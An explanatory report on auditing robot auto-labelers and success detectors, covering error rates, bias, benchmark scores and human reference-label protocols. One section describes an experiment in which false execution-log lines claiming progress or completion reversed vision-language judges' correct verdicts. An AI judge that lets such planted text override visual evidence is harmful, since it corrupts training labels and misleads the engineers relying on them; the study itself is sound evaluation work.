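# Auditing automatic robot labels with small human samples and statistical correction

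## Machine labels in robot training data and the errors they can contain

Robots that learn from their own work produce recordings faster than people can watch them. An *episode* is one recorded attempt at a task, including the instruction the robot received, the video and the sensor data. Using an episode as training data usually requires knowing how it ended. Large fleets increasingly rely on an *auto-labeler* for this, which is software that labels episodes without a person. A *success detector* is an auto-labeler that determines whether the robot achieved its task. Other auto-labelers detect events, such as a collision or a dropped object.

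These programs make mistakes. In an audit, people carefully review a small sample of the episodes, and the auditor uses their labels to estimate how often the programs err and how far off their totals are. The audit treats these human labels, called *reference labels*, as the truth.

### The fleet learning loop

*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop on 16 two-armed robots, with tasks from restocking grocery shelves to brewing tea. All the robots run the same policy, the model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. They upload whole episodes to a central learner, which updates the policy and sends a new version back every 50 training steps. Four hours of operation produced about 60 robot-hours of recordings. The reward is 1 when an episode ends in success and 0 otherwise. Some tasks take three to five minutes, so a single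 reward covers several thousand movements, and if it is wrong, the algorithm reinforces the wrong behavior.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers up to 96 robots, uses labels differently. Successful episodes go into a shared store, and the policy learns to imitate the actions recorded there. The system uses failed episodes as search queries. It takes up to three seconds of video from shortly before the end of a failed attempt, looks for similar stretches in the successful episodes, and trains on those more often. Mislabeling a failure as a success would add bad actions to the store, and mislabeling a success as a failure would make the system search for examples of a difficulty that never arose.

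In that experiment, the robots generated all the new actions, but human operators labeled the outcomes. This is workable when operators are already resetting the scenes, but much less so for robots spread across shops and warehouses. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) states more generally that autonomous collection scales only when the outcome labels and resets are reliable.

The same label can also have several uses at once. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026), a release of 3,718 labelled real-robot episodes, lists filtering data for imitation, conditioning a policy on outcome quality and computing end-of-episode rewards. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) add ranking competing policies and deciding whether to retry a failed attempt. They observe that developers typically treat the label as ground truth in all these uses.

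### How software decides that an attempt succeeded

The oldest kind of auto-labeler is a scripted check, a rule that someone writes for one task. *Physical AI* gives the example of QT-Opt, a grasping project that used a simple outcome rule to label over 580,000 attempts made by seven arms in roughly 800 robot-hours. Warehouses already record similar outcomes in their system logs. In *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) took success and failure labels for real warehouse operations from these logs and reserved human annotators for the more expensive work of explaining what went wrong.

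Scripts can also check another model's output against an outside record, if one exists. In *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels*, Grannen, Pan and colleagues (2025) sent a robot along the shelves of a university library, where a model read the titles and call numbers in each image. A script compared the readings with the library catalogue and kept 5,019 of 8,232 images for training. Most manipulation tasks, such as folding a shirt or inserting a plug, have no such record, so they need a labeler that judges the images themselves.

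Such a labeler can be a classifier trained on examples from the scene. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *AutoEval*, a system that tests robot policies around the clock. They collected about 1,000 images of success and failure states per task in less than ten minutes, then fine-tuned a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text together) to answer a question such as whether the drawer is open. One test station ran about 850 episodes in 24 hours and needed human intervention three times.

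The other way is to use a vision-language model as a general judge, with no new training for each task. *RADAR* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite the robot's command as a question about where things are in the final image. A vision-language model answers the question, and a separate step converts the answer to true or false. Chen (2026) publicly released *RoboJev*, a judge that takes the instruction, ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other cameras. It converts the model's scores for the words "true" and "false" into a probability of success, then applies a cut-off of 0.5 to produce a label. *RoboReward* (Lee, 2026) used a judge of this kind to supply rewards to a real robot, because human labelling is laborious and hand-written objectives are brittle.

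Some detectors affect the recording as well as the label. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how many time steps remain until the goal. When the prediction falls below a very small threshold, the system declares success and ends the episode. If it does this too early, later reviewers can't see how the attempt would have ended. In *FIERCE*, by Tan, Tu and colleagues (2026), learned scores for progress and risk adjust the reward along the way, but an independent check determines the final outcome, and the training ignores outcomes that nobody could establish.

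### One hundred thousand episodes

An invented data set makes the possible errors concrete. A fleet has recorded 100,000 episodes, and its success detector has labelled 80,000 of them success and 20,000 failure. Suppose that careful reviewers could watch every one, and that every episode has a clear outcome. The full comparison would look like this:

| | Reference: success | Reference: failure | Total |
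|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Machine: success | 72,000 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| Machine: failure | 3,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 75,000 | 25,000 | 100,000 |

The 8,000 episodes at the top right are *false successes*, which the machine labels success and the reference labels failure. The 3,000 at the lower left are *missed successes*, which the machine labels failure and the reference labels success. In practice, the fleet's owner knows only the machine totals in the rightmost column and has to estimate the rest from a sample.

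Every rate in common use is a ratio of numbers in this table.

| Rate | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Machine success rate | share of all episodes that the machine labels success | 80,000 / 100,000 | 80% |
| True success rate | share of all episodes that really succeed | 75,000 / 100,000 | 75% |
| False-success share | share of machine-labelled successes that are really failures | 8,000 / 80,000 | 10% |
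| False-positive rate | share of real failures that the machine labels success | 8,000 / 25,000 | 32% |
| Sensitivity | share of real successes that the machine labels success | 72,000 / 75,000 | 96% |
| Specificity | share of real failures that the machine labels failure | 17,000 / 25,000 | 68% |
| Accuracy | share of all labels that are right | 89,000 / 100,000 | 89% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of sensitivity and specificity | (0.96 + 0.68) / 2 | 0.82 |

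Specificity and the false-positive rate add up to 100%. The same definitions apply to an event detector, with "event" in place of "success".

The false-success share and the false-positive rate both count the same 8,000 episodes, but the share divides them by all machine-labelled successes, giving 10%, while the rate divides them by all real failures, giving 32%. The share matters to an engineer who is about to train a policy on the machine-labelled successes, because one in ten of the attempts the policy will imitate is a failure. An engineer who wants to know whether the detector can recognize failures needs the rate, which shows that it misses nearly a third of them. The rate is much higher than the share because real successes outnumber real failures three to one here, which makes the labelled successes a much larger group than the real failures.

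The false-success share therefore depends on the robots as well as on the detector. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a weaker policy that succeeds half the time, the machine correctly labels 48,000 of 50,000 real successes but also labels 16,000 of 50,000 real failures as successes. The false-success share is now 16,000 out of 64,000, or 25%, and the machine success rate is 64% when the true rate is 50%. For a policy that succeeds 95% of the time, the machine rate is 92.8%, which is below the true rate because there are so few failures to mislabel that missed successes outnumber false ones.

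Label errors also distort comparisons between policies. A real improvement from 50% to 75% appears in the machine labels as a rise from 64% to 80%, so a 25-point gain looks like 16 points. These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one policy to the next, which is optimistic because a new policy may well fail in new ways.

Overall accuracy does not show these differences. A second detector that made 3,000 false successes and 8,000 missed successes on the same episodes would also be 89% accurate. But it would put the success rate at 70% instead of 80%, only 4.3% of its successes would be false, and it would mislabel 12% of failures instead of 32%. It would clearly be better for imitation data, though it would discard more good episodes. Software that labels every episode a success would be 75% accurate here despite having learned nothing. Its balanced accuracy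 would be 0.50, the value for chance, which is why researchers who test detectors often prefer that measure. To calculate the false-success share, one still needs the two rates behind balanced accuracy and the true mix of successes and failures.

### Random error and bias

The machine success rate is five points too high. Whether more data would help depends on where an error comes from.

Random error comes from chance differences between samples. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly evaluated one unchanged policy, with 50 trials per evaluation, and the first seven scores stayed within about 10% of each other, which they regard as natural variation. Statisticians measure this scatter by the *variance* of an estimate or by its square root, the standard error. For a proportion *p* from *n* independent episodes, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

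*Bias* is error that stays in the same direction when a measurement is repeated. Navasardyan and colleagues found that vision-language judges tend to answer "success" when the evidence is ambiguous, and they mention failures that real robots produce, such as a peg that stops just short of insertion. If a detector labels one such peg a success, it will probably make the same mistake on similar pegs, so averaging over more labels will not remove the error.

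A *confidence interval* expresses random error as a range around an estimate. A method for 95% intervals should produce ranges that contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The share that actually contain it is the method's *coverage*. The 95% applies to the method, so any single interval may miss the true value. For a proportion from a reasonably large sample, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

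Now treat the invented episodes as a sample of what the fleet does under unchanged conditions, and compute intervals from the machine labels alone. With 1,000 episodes the interval would run from about 77.5% to 82.5%. With all 100,000 it narrows to between 79.75% and 80.25%, and with a million to between 79.92% and 80.08%. The true rate is 75%, and every one of these intervals misses it. They are perfectly good intervals for the share of episodes that this detector would label success, which is not what anybody wanted to know. More machine labels have only made the wrong answer look more certain. (If the owner cares about these 100,000 episodes and no others, there is no sampling error at all, and the count of successes is still 5,000 too high.)

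Published intervals need the same care. Chen gives 95% intervals for RoboJev's scores and states that they reflect variation among the test episodes but do not account for a move to new laboratories or for similarities between episodes.

The average squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. For the 100,000 machine labels, the variance is negligible, so the typical error is five points, nearly all of it bias. A random sample of human-reviewed episodes has no such bias if the reference labels are right, and its standard error falls to five points at only 75 episodes. For estimating the success rate, 75 careful checks are therefore about as accurate as 100,000 labels from this detector. With 1,000 checks, the standard error is about 1.4 points.

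### The audit problem

The machine labels are still useful because they cover every episode and cost far less than human labels. By Chen's figures, RoboJev costs about $0.19 per 1,000 labels in computing time, so labeling the whole invented data set would cost about $19. These figures exclude the cost of preparing the video and running the service. At an assumed one minute per episode, a person would need almost 1,700 hours to review the whole data set, but fewer than 17 hours to review 1,000 episodes.

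The auditor therefore has many machine labels with an unknown bias and a few human labels, which give estimates with a lot of random error. They have to use these labels both to correct the total and to find the wrong labels. In the example, the corrected total should fall from 80,000 successes to about 75,000, with a confidence interval that has its stated coverage. A random check of 1,000 episodes would find only about 110 of the 11,000 wrong labels.

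A detector can estimate the overall success rate accurately and still mislabel many episodes, because false successes raise the count of successes and missed successes lower it. The five-point error is what remains after 3,000 of each cancel out. A detector that made 5,000 mistakes of each kind would give exactly the right success rate, but 10,000 episodes would still go into training with the wrong label.

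## How often success detectors are wrong

The detector in the invented data set has a balanced accuracy of 0.82. That would beat all 13 models that Navasardyan and colleagues tested in September 2026 on FailBench, their collection of 2,197 robot attempts. The best model averaged 0.77, and several did little better than guessing. Developers often publish much higher scores for their own detectors. The difference comes largely from which episodes a test contains.

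### A test on fourteen sources

Most earlier tests took all their episodes from one collection effort, so the robot, camera position and type of task hardly varied. Navasardyan and colleagues screened about 30 public data sets and kept 14, 12 from real robots and two from simulation. Each data set had to include its own outcome labels, which came from operators rating attempts as they recorded them, laboratory staff scoring a policy they were evaluating, or a simulator checking the final state. About three quarters of the failures occurred naturally. People staged most of the others or created them by altering the record of a successful attempt.

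These labels are an imperfect reference. The researchers inspected about a quarter of the episodes by hand and replaced any whose label looked wrong or ambiguous. They also left out attempts with intermediate grades, such as those an operator had rated "suboptimal". A working fleet can't leave out its borderline attempts, so the cases its detector labels are probably harder than these.

The final set has 1,176 failures and 1,021 successes. The main score is the plain average of a model's balanced accuracy on 13 of the 14 sources, leaving out one that contains only failures and so has no balanced accuracy. Six of the models are general vision-language models, two were trained for robot work in general, and five were fine-tuned to detect robot failures. The table gives results for seven of the 13 models.

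| Model | Type | Mean of 13 sources | Assembly tasks | Staged tabletop failures |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | general | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-4-31B | general | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | general | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Guardian | specialist | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| RoboReward-8B | specialist | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| RoboFAC-7B | specialist | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | specialist | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

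Navasardyan and colleagues compared each of the five specialists with the general model it started from on this mixture, using the same prompt and images. All five specialists scored lower, but two of the differences were negligible and the largest was 0.09.

### Errors follow the visible evidence

Gemini 3 Flash scores 0.90 on one source and 0.60 on another, and this difference is much larger than the gap between it and the next-best model. The low score comes from assembly tasks, in which people steered a robot arm through operations on a standard task board. In a picture of the whole workspace, a fully inserted peg may differ from a partly inserted one by only a few dozen pixels. The assembly set has 124 episodes, so a score near 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.04, and even the best model is barely distinguishable from chance.

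Detectors' error rates also vary by type of failure. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector that compares images from before and after an action. On the paper's own test sets, the detector recognized 96% of the failures in which nothing had changed and 89% of those in which the gripper missed its object, but only 61% of those in which the robot handled the right object but left it in the wrong place or state. An annotator also read the detector's written reasoning for 300 test cases. In 68% to 93% of the errors, depending on the test set, the detector had described the images wrongly before it began to reason about them.

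Older, single-task detectors had the same difficulty. In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) wrote a script to judge whether a robot had folded a sock in half. Its false positive and false negative rates were both about 20%. A classifier trained on 200 demonstrations and roughly 700 hand-labelled attempts was still wrong about 15% of the time. One common failure, a sock folded twice into a Z, is hard to see without depth data. The researchers then switched to hanging objects on a hook and placing a nut on a peg, where a script that checked the color of a few pixels at the hook or peg, and whether the gripper had opened, made almost no errors. *RoboCat* (2023) used trained reward models to read the state of a tabletop and choose which policy to run next, but its developers counted successes by eye for a published comparison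 of stacking policies.

The peg script worked because someone had specified exactly where to look. Navasardyan and colleagues tried to automate that step. A model receives four frames and the instruction, and draws a rectangle around the part of the scene that decides the outcome. A second model call then judges the cropped video. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, the average score rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong. The score rose by 11 points on one simulated source and fell by 4.5 on a bin-picking source, while assembly improved only from 0.567 to 0.591. Cropping changed 383 labels to produce that small average gain, so for an auditor, a cropped detector is a new detector.

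Combining models helped even less. A majority vote of the three strongest models scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone, and cost about three times as much to run. On assembly, the vote scored only 0.55. If the three models had made mistakes independently, and at similar rates on successes and failures, the vote would have scored roughly 0.83. They evidently misjudge many of the same episodes, so agreement between detectors is weak evidence that a label is right.

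### Which way the errors lean

The claim that vision-language models tend to answer "success" on ambiguous evidence is less well supported than their scores. Navasardyan and colleagues inferred it mainly by reading one model's reasoning, that of Gemma-4-31B, on a small share of its errors and without a fixed protocol. In one episode, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model's reasoning describes the apple as clearly inside the bowl. In another, the model answers "success" because grapes appear to be in the gripper from one camera, although two other views show them still on the table. Longer reasoning did not prevent such mistakes, as the model's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones.

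Other detectors underestimate success. In one source, RoboFAC-7B labelled all 30 failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Chen's RoboJev tends to underestimate the probability of success in laboratories that are new to it. An auditor therefore can't assume that the machine success rate is too high.

### Developers' own scores

Pacaud and colleagues report that Guardian recognizes 91% of successful executions and 76% of failed ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.835. (They call the 9% of successes that Guardian misses the false-positive rate, because they count a detected failure as the positive result. This report counts a detected success as positive, so the false-positive rate is 24%.) On FailBench, which has different episodes, Guardian's balanced accuracy is 0.63. Most of Guardian's own test episodes come from two sets in which the developers made failures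 out of successful attempts by disturbing the simulated robot's actions, changing the written instruction, or replacing the final image with the first one. Guardian was trained on failures made in the same ways.

The independent test by Navasardyan and colleagues roughly reproduced Guardian's results on familiar data. Guardian scored 0.85 on one of its developers' test sets, equal to the published figure, and 0.74 on another, where the developers reported 0.77. On the 11 other sources it averaged 0.60, below the 0.64 of the general model it was built from.

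Some of the published figures are plain accuracy, which depends on the mix of successes and failures. RoboFAC reports 80.6% accuracy on a test set in which 79.7% of the episodes were failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have scored almost as well. RoboFAC-7B comes close to always answering "failure". If it recognized 2 in 30 successes and every failure among the 100,000 invented episodes, it would correctly label 5,000 of the 75,000 successes and all 25,000 failures, for an accuracy of 30%.

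*I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) uses an even mix of successes and failures, but the failures are all of one kind. Each pairs a recording of a successful simulated task with a wrong instruction from the same category, such as "lift the blue block" for a robot that lifts the red one. The detector reached 90% accuracy on these pairs and, after some further training, 74% on real recordings of the same kind of mismatch. FailSense-Calvin-3B, the version in FailBench, scored 0.50. Pacaud and colleagues also ran I-FailSense on three real-world test sets and found accuracies between 43% and 53%, so the low score does not depend on one group's test setup.

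RoboJev, from October 2026, has the highest published score in this group. Chen reports a balanced accuracy of 0.952 on 268 held-out episodes from SO-101 arms, low-cost robots that also appear in the training data. The test episodes came from separate recording sessions, but mostly showed tasks the model had already trained on. The model scored 0.925 on the 80 episodes from two tasks that were absent from its robot training. Chen examined the test sets while developing the model, so the scores may be somewhat inflated.

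The abstract of the RoboJev paper reports an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.890 for 459 episodes from unfamiliar laboratories and robots. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A detector that ranks every success above every failure has an AUROC of 1, and chance is 0.5. Because AUROC measures only the ranking, it does not depend on the cut-off that turns scores into labels. The 0.890 is not comparable with the 0.952, which is a balanced accuracy. The move to unfamiliar settings lowers AUROC from 0.993 to 0.890 and balanced accuracy from 0.952 to 0.782.

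The usual cut-off of 0.5 is also harder to justify in the new settings. A detector is *calibrated* if its scores match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the episodes scored near 0.8 should be successes. The average gap between score and frequency was 0.032 on the SO-101 episodes and 0.148 on the unfamiliar ones. Human labels from the new site could help an engineer choose a better cut-off, but this would not fix how the detector ranks episodes.

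| Detector | Developers' own test | Result | Less familiar data | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Guardian | mostly constructed failures | 0.835 balanced accuracy | FailBench, without its two home sources | 0.60 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 80% failures | 80.6% accuracy | FailBench | 0.51 |
| I-FailSense | simulated, wrong instructions | 90% accuracy | FailBench | 0.50 |
| RoboJev | SO-101, separate sessions | 0.952 balanced accuracy | Chen's unfamiliar laboratories and robots | 0.78 |

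Newer general models also made frequent errors on the unfamiliar episodes, where Chen measured balanced accuracies of 0.778 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.791 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.739 for Claude Opus 5.5. These models received four frames while RoboJev received ten, so the figures don't establish which judge is better. The model RoboJev was fine-tuned from, given the same ten frames, scored 0.794, slightly above RoboJev. Fine-tuning raised its score on the SO-101 episodes from 0.881 to 0.952 but did not improve it on the unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar set is less varied than its size suggests, because one of its eight settings supplies 218 of the 459 episodes.

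Success detectors can score very differently even on episodes from the same source. The SO-101 episodes come from ArmnetBench, which is also one of FailBench's 14 sources. On FailBench's ArmnetBench episodes, the best model in the main comparison scored 0.78, while the recent general models that Chen tested scored between 0.92 and 0.93. Better models may account for part of the difference. But FailBench includes only attempts by the strongest ArmnetBench policy, whose failures may be less obvious, while Chen's test draws on seven policies.

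Chen also collected 200 public videos and had one person label them. For 65 of the videos, that person could not tell whether the robot had succeeded. RoboJev's 93.3% accuracy was measured only on the other 135, but an auto-labeler would have had to label all 200.

### False lines in the execution log

A labeler may receive text besides the instruction, such as status messages from the robot's software. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, tested whether such text can change a verdict when the images stay the same. Human annotators had already labeled 240 short clips, half as moving toward the task's goal and half as moving away from it, and three vision-language models had to classify the same clips. The researchers then added either one line claiming progress or a neutral line of similar length about how the camera had recorded the frames.

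A model could guess many of these answers without looking at the motion, because 97 of the 120 progress clips came from the start of an episode, compared with only 3 of the 120 setback clips. Zhao and Yang therefore counted only setback clips that a model judged correctly in both directions, answering "away" when the frames ran forward and "toward" when they ran backward. Any later change in these verdicts is more likely to come from the added text.

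In a stronger manipulation, another model wrote eight sentences for each task, all claiming that the robot had completed it. The researchers took the first sentence that changed the verdict, asked again with it, and counted the change only if it happened both times. They repeated the procedure with eight unrelated lines about the logging software.

| Judge | Changed by false progress line | Changed by neutral line | Changed by false "task complete" line | Changed by unrelated line |
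|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16 of 95 | 7 of 95 | 6 of 63 | 8 of 63 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 17 of 74 | 3 of 74 | 37 of 73 | 7 of 73 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 of 91 | 0 of 91 | not tested | not tested |

The false progress line changed verdicts 10 to 35 percentage points more often than the neutral line did. The claim of completion reversed half of Qwen's correct verdicts and had no detectable effect on Gemini's. Averaged over all eight sentences, the effect on Qwen was still 36 points above that of the unrelated lines, so selecting the most persuasive sentence explains little of it. One of the researchers checked the 37 clips whose verdicts were reversed and found that the last frame contradicted the claim in 29 and that the frames were inconclusive in the other eight.

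With a one-line warning that the log might be inaccurate, GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1 verdict instead of 32. But with the warning, Gemini gained nothing from accurate logs. Zhao and Yang recommend withholding the log when the pictures are enough to answer the question.

The experiment concerns progress within short clips and uses invented log lines, so its percentages are not error rates for final success labels. Nobody has measured how often labelers in real fleets read such text. But a controller may log a completed placement after the object has slipped, and a labeler that relies on the log would repeat the error.

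### From published scores to a local audit

Correcting a total requires a detector's sensitivity and specificity separately. Many publications give only their average or an AUROC, which would not be enough even if it held exactly on a new fleet. If Guardian's sensitivity of 91% and specificity of 76% applied to the invented episodes, it would label 68,250 real successes and 6,000 failures as successes. Its machine success rate would be 74.25%, very close to the true 75%. The invented detector has nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.82 against Guardian's 0.835, but its machine rate is 80%. The results above also show how much sensitivity and specificity can change with the site and the task, so an auditor has to measure both on the fleet's own episodes.

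The published tests are more useful for deciding how to divide those episodes before review. A *stratum* is a group of episodes from which the auditor draws a separate random sample. The auditor can sensibly separate tasks whose outcome depends on contact or exact final position from tasks in which an object visibly moves from one place to another. Strata can also be based on camera view, since a wide shot may hide what a close one would show. It also makes sense to separate sites and robots that are new to the detector from familiar ones, and episodes whose labeler read a log from those whose labeler did not. The machine's label and score are available for every episode, so they can define strata too. However the auditor groups the videos, identifying failures that no camera records requires other evidence.

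Each extra division leaves fewer human checks per group. Six yes-or-no divisions would create 64 groups, so 1,000 checks spread evenly would put fewer than 16 in each.

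## Getting human labels that can serve as the reference

The audit treats the reference label as the truth. If a reviewer marks a half-seated plug as a success, a correct machine label of "failure" is counted as an error and a wrong label of "success" is counted as correct. Even attentive reviewers make such mistakes when they disagree about what success means, or when the cameras missed the part of the scene that decides it.

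### A written success rule

An instruction rarely settles what counts as success in every case. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the built-in success checks of RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen benchmark, with human labels for 6,500 attempts. The checks agreed with the human labels on only 69% of attempts. They accepted a mug lying on its side under a coffee dispenser and a blender lid that left part of the opening uncovered. They also accepted an attempt in which the robot was supposed to lower the heat under a kettle but raised it, because the check tested only whether the knob was within the low range.

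PROVE is a software judge that writes the conditions for success before it receives any image of the outcome. When it wrote them from the instruction alone, it added needless requirements, such as closing a cabinet door that had been open from the start, and rejected 17.8% of real successes. When it also had images of the starting scene and the target object, it rejected 7.8%. Human labelers can follow the same order by reading the instruction and looking at the start of the episode, writing the success conditions, and only then watching the ending.

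For an invented task, "put the red mug on the mat", the rule might cover these cases:

| What happens | Outcome | Additional note |
|---|---|---|
| The robot places the mug, then knocks it over while withdrawing | failure | placed, then lost |
| The arm misses the mug but bumps the tray, and the mug slides onto the mat | success | accidental |
| The robot puts a blue mug on the mat | failure | wrong object |
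| The mug touches the mat, but the gripper still holds it at the end | failure | not released |

Some of these choices are open to argument. The first attempt would count as a success if the mug only had to stand on the mat at some moment. The accidental success belongs in a count of outcomes, but an engineer choosing attempts to imitate would want to leave it out, so the note is separate from the label. The detector and the reviewers need to use the same rule, whichever one the fleet's owner chooses, because otherwise the audit partly measures the difference between their definitions.

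Annotators can apply the rule more easily when it is split into separate questions. In *SC3-Eval* (2026), a method for testing robot policies in generated video, annotators answered yes or no on whether the robot had followed the instruction, lifted the object and placed it. Annotators can also grade quality on its own scale. For *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers graded 908 successful runs as high, medium or low quality. On one task, a medium grade allowed at most one collision with surrounding objects or one drop.

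### Episodes, intervals and events

A success detector outputs one label per episode, so the reviewer should also give one label per episode. With an event detector, the auditor can score whole episodes, individual events or fixed time intervals. Suppose an arm touches a shelf three times in a one-minute episode and the detector reports two of the contacts. If the auditor scores the whole episode, the detector is right, because there was contact. If the auditor scores events, the detector found two out of three. If the auditor scores ten-second intervals, the result depends on when the touches happen.

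The choice also determines which error rates an audit can measure. An audit by event can measure sensitivity but not specificity, because specificity requires a count of negatives and there is no natural way to count contacts that did not happen. An audit by episode or interval can count the episodes or intervals without a contact.

Matching events requires a tolerance for differences in timing. For *RoboInF* (2026), a benchmark of how faithfully robots follow instructions, an annotator marked contact times in 16 recordings, then marked them again at least 24 hours later without seeing the first marks. The two marks for each contact differed by 0.052 seconds on average. A tolerance of half a second would be generous for contacts like these, although this comparison involved only one annotator, and a second person might mark different moments.

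Finer categories can also reduce agreement. *RoboGaze* (2026), which evaluates generated robot videos, has 30 types of failure but reports results for six broader categories because annotators agree at that level.

### What reviewers see

Reviewers should not see the machine's label or score, because either could influence borderline decisions. *SC3-Eval* also removed each video's source from the file names and metadata, shuffled the order, and did not tell annotators how many videos came from each source. An auditor should take the same precautions with folders sorted by machine verdict. Withholding the robot's status log is also sensible, because false log lines changed the verdicts of vision-language models in one experiment, though it did not test people.

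Reviewers need the instruction, the starting scene and the whole recording from every camera. They can tell that the robot turned the kettle's knob the wrong way only by comparing the scene before and after. A second view can show whether a gripper is holding an object or is just in front of it. The recording should also run long enough for objects to settle.

Giving reviewers a picture of the ideal result is more doubtful. Lyu and colleagues had an image generator draw a plausible ending, which helped their software write the conditions. When the software also had the picture while judging the outcome, its agreement with people fell from 96.8% to 90.4%. The picture showed only one valid arrangement, and the researchers suspect that it made the software less likely to accept others. Human reviewers may react differently, but a written rule avoids the risk.

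### Second reviews and disagreements

A second person should independently label a random share of the episodes. Lyu and colleagues did this for 1,000 of their 6,500 attempts, and the labels matched on 95.4%. In *PACER* (2026), a study of robots that take computers apart, two raters followed a written rubric on three sets of 100 cases. They agreed on all 100 cases for "success", 98 for "wrong location" and 93 for "near", which is a matter of degree.

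Raw agreement can look high by chance when most episodes have the same label. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. Suppose two reviewers each pass 75% of 200 episodes and agree on 190. The observed agreement is 0.95, the chance agreement is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, and kappa is 0.87. If they instead look for collisions and each marks four of the 200 episodes, with one episode in common, they agree on 194 episodes, or 97%, but kappa is 0.23.

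A third reviewer who sees neither earlier label can settle a disagreement. If the labeling rule did not cover the case, the auditor should amend it and have reviewers relabel all earlier episodes of that kind. The original labels are worth keeping because agreement between reviewers has to be calculated from the labels they gave before any discussion.

Ordering a second review only when the human and the machine disagree would correct human mistakes that make the machine look worse and leave those that make it look better. Lyu and colleagues reviewed disagreements for a different purpose. On four robot policies, their judge and the simulator's checks differed in 8,677 attempts, and annotators who saw neither verdict agreed with the judge in 95.4% of them. That comparison shows which of the two is usually right when they differ, but it misses attempts that both got wrong.

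### Two audits of machine judges

Audits from outside robotics offer useful examples. In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade answers to questions about images, then checked its grades. From each of seven data sets, they drew 25 answers the model had marked correct and 25 it had marked incorrect. One of the researchers graded them without seeing the model's grades. Two answers did not allow a clear yes or no. On the other 348, the researcher and the model agreed 342 times. The model was stricter in three of the six disagreements and more lenient in the other three.

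The balanced draw tests both verdicts equally well, even when one is rare. But because the draw is balanced, the 98.3% agreement doesn't estimate agreement across all the judge's grades unless the auditor reweights it. The researchers also point out that one annotator's labels aren't ground truth, so the six disagreements are not necessarily the judge's errors.

In the other audit, reported in *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2026), three experts rated 69 records of an AI system's map and data analyses as good, partial or poor. They did not see the automatic score or know which version of the system had produced each record. Their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.67). This measure is related to kappa but allows for several raters and for degrees of difference between ratings. Adding the automatic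 rater as a fourth rater gave an alpha of 0.57.

The automatic rater thus agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. That is reasonable for open-ended analysis, but single labels from such a panel would be a poor reference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the automatic score averaged only 0.01 above the experts' mean, but the typical difference on a single record was 0.20. Someone auditing robot labels who found agreement this low should revise the rule or improve the evidence before paying for more labels.

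### Unclear episodes

Reviewers need an "unclear" option, and ideally they would give a reason when they use it. If the rule is ambiguous, the auditor can amend it, but if an arm hid the object, only other evidence can settle the label. PROVE's software judge counts any condition it cannot confirm as unmet. That is a cautious way to select training data, but in a success-rate estimate it would count attempts as robot failures when the camera view was too poor to confirm success.

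Suppose reviewers check 1,000 random episodes from the invented fleet:

| | Success | Failure | Unclear | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Machine: success | 710 | 70 | 20 | 800 |
| Machine: failure | 20 | 170 | 10 | 200 |
| Total | 730 | 240 | 30 | 1,000 |

The success rate is 73% if all the unclear episodes are failures and 76% if all are successes. The false-success share is between 8.75% (70 of 800) and 11.25% (90 of 800). Dropping the unclear episodes gives a success rate of 75.3%, but this assumes that they succeed as often as the others, which may well be false for episodes that end out of sight.

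Sampling error widens the range further. The 95% interval around the lower figure, 73%, starts at 70.2%, and the interval around the higher figure, 76%, ends at 78.6%. A larger sample would bring these limits closer to 73% and 76% but would not close the gap between the two figures. In Chen's collection of 200 public videos, the annotator could not judge 65, so the gap would be 32.5 points.

### Evidence beyond the video

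Some failures barely show in the recorded data. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) studied them in simulation with ALOHA, a two-armed robot that had to transfer a cube or insert a peg. Bedi shifted and turned the objects slightly and varied their friction, so that a scripted controller sometimes failed. A simple check was then used to label each episode a success or failure from joint data alone, meaning measurements of the arms' movements. The true outcome came from the simulator's hidden record of the object's position.

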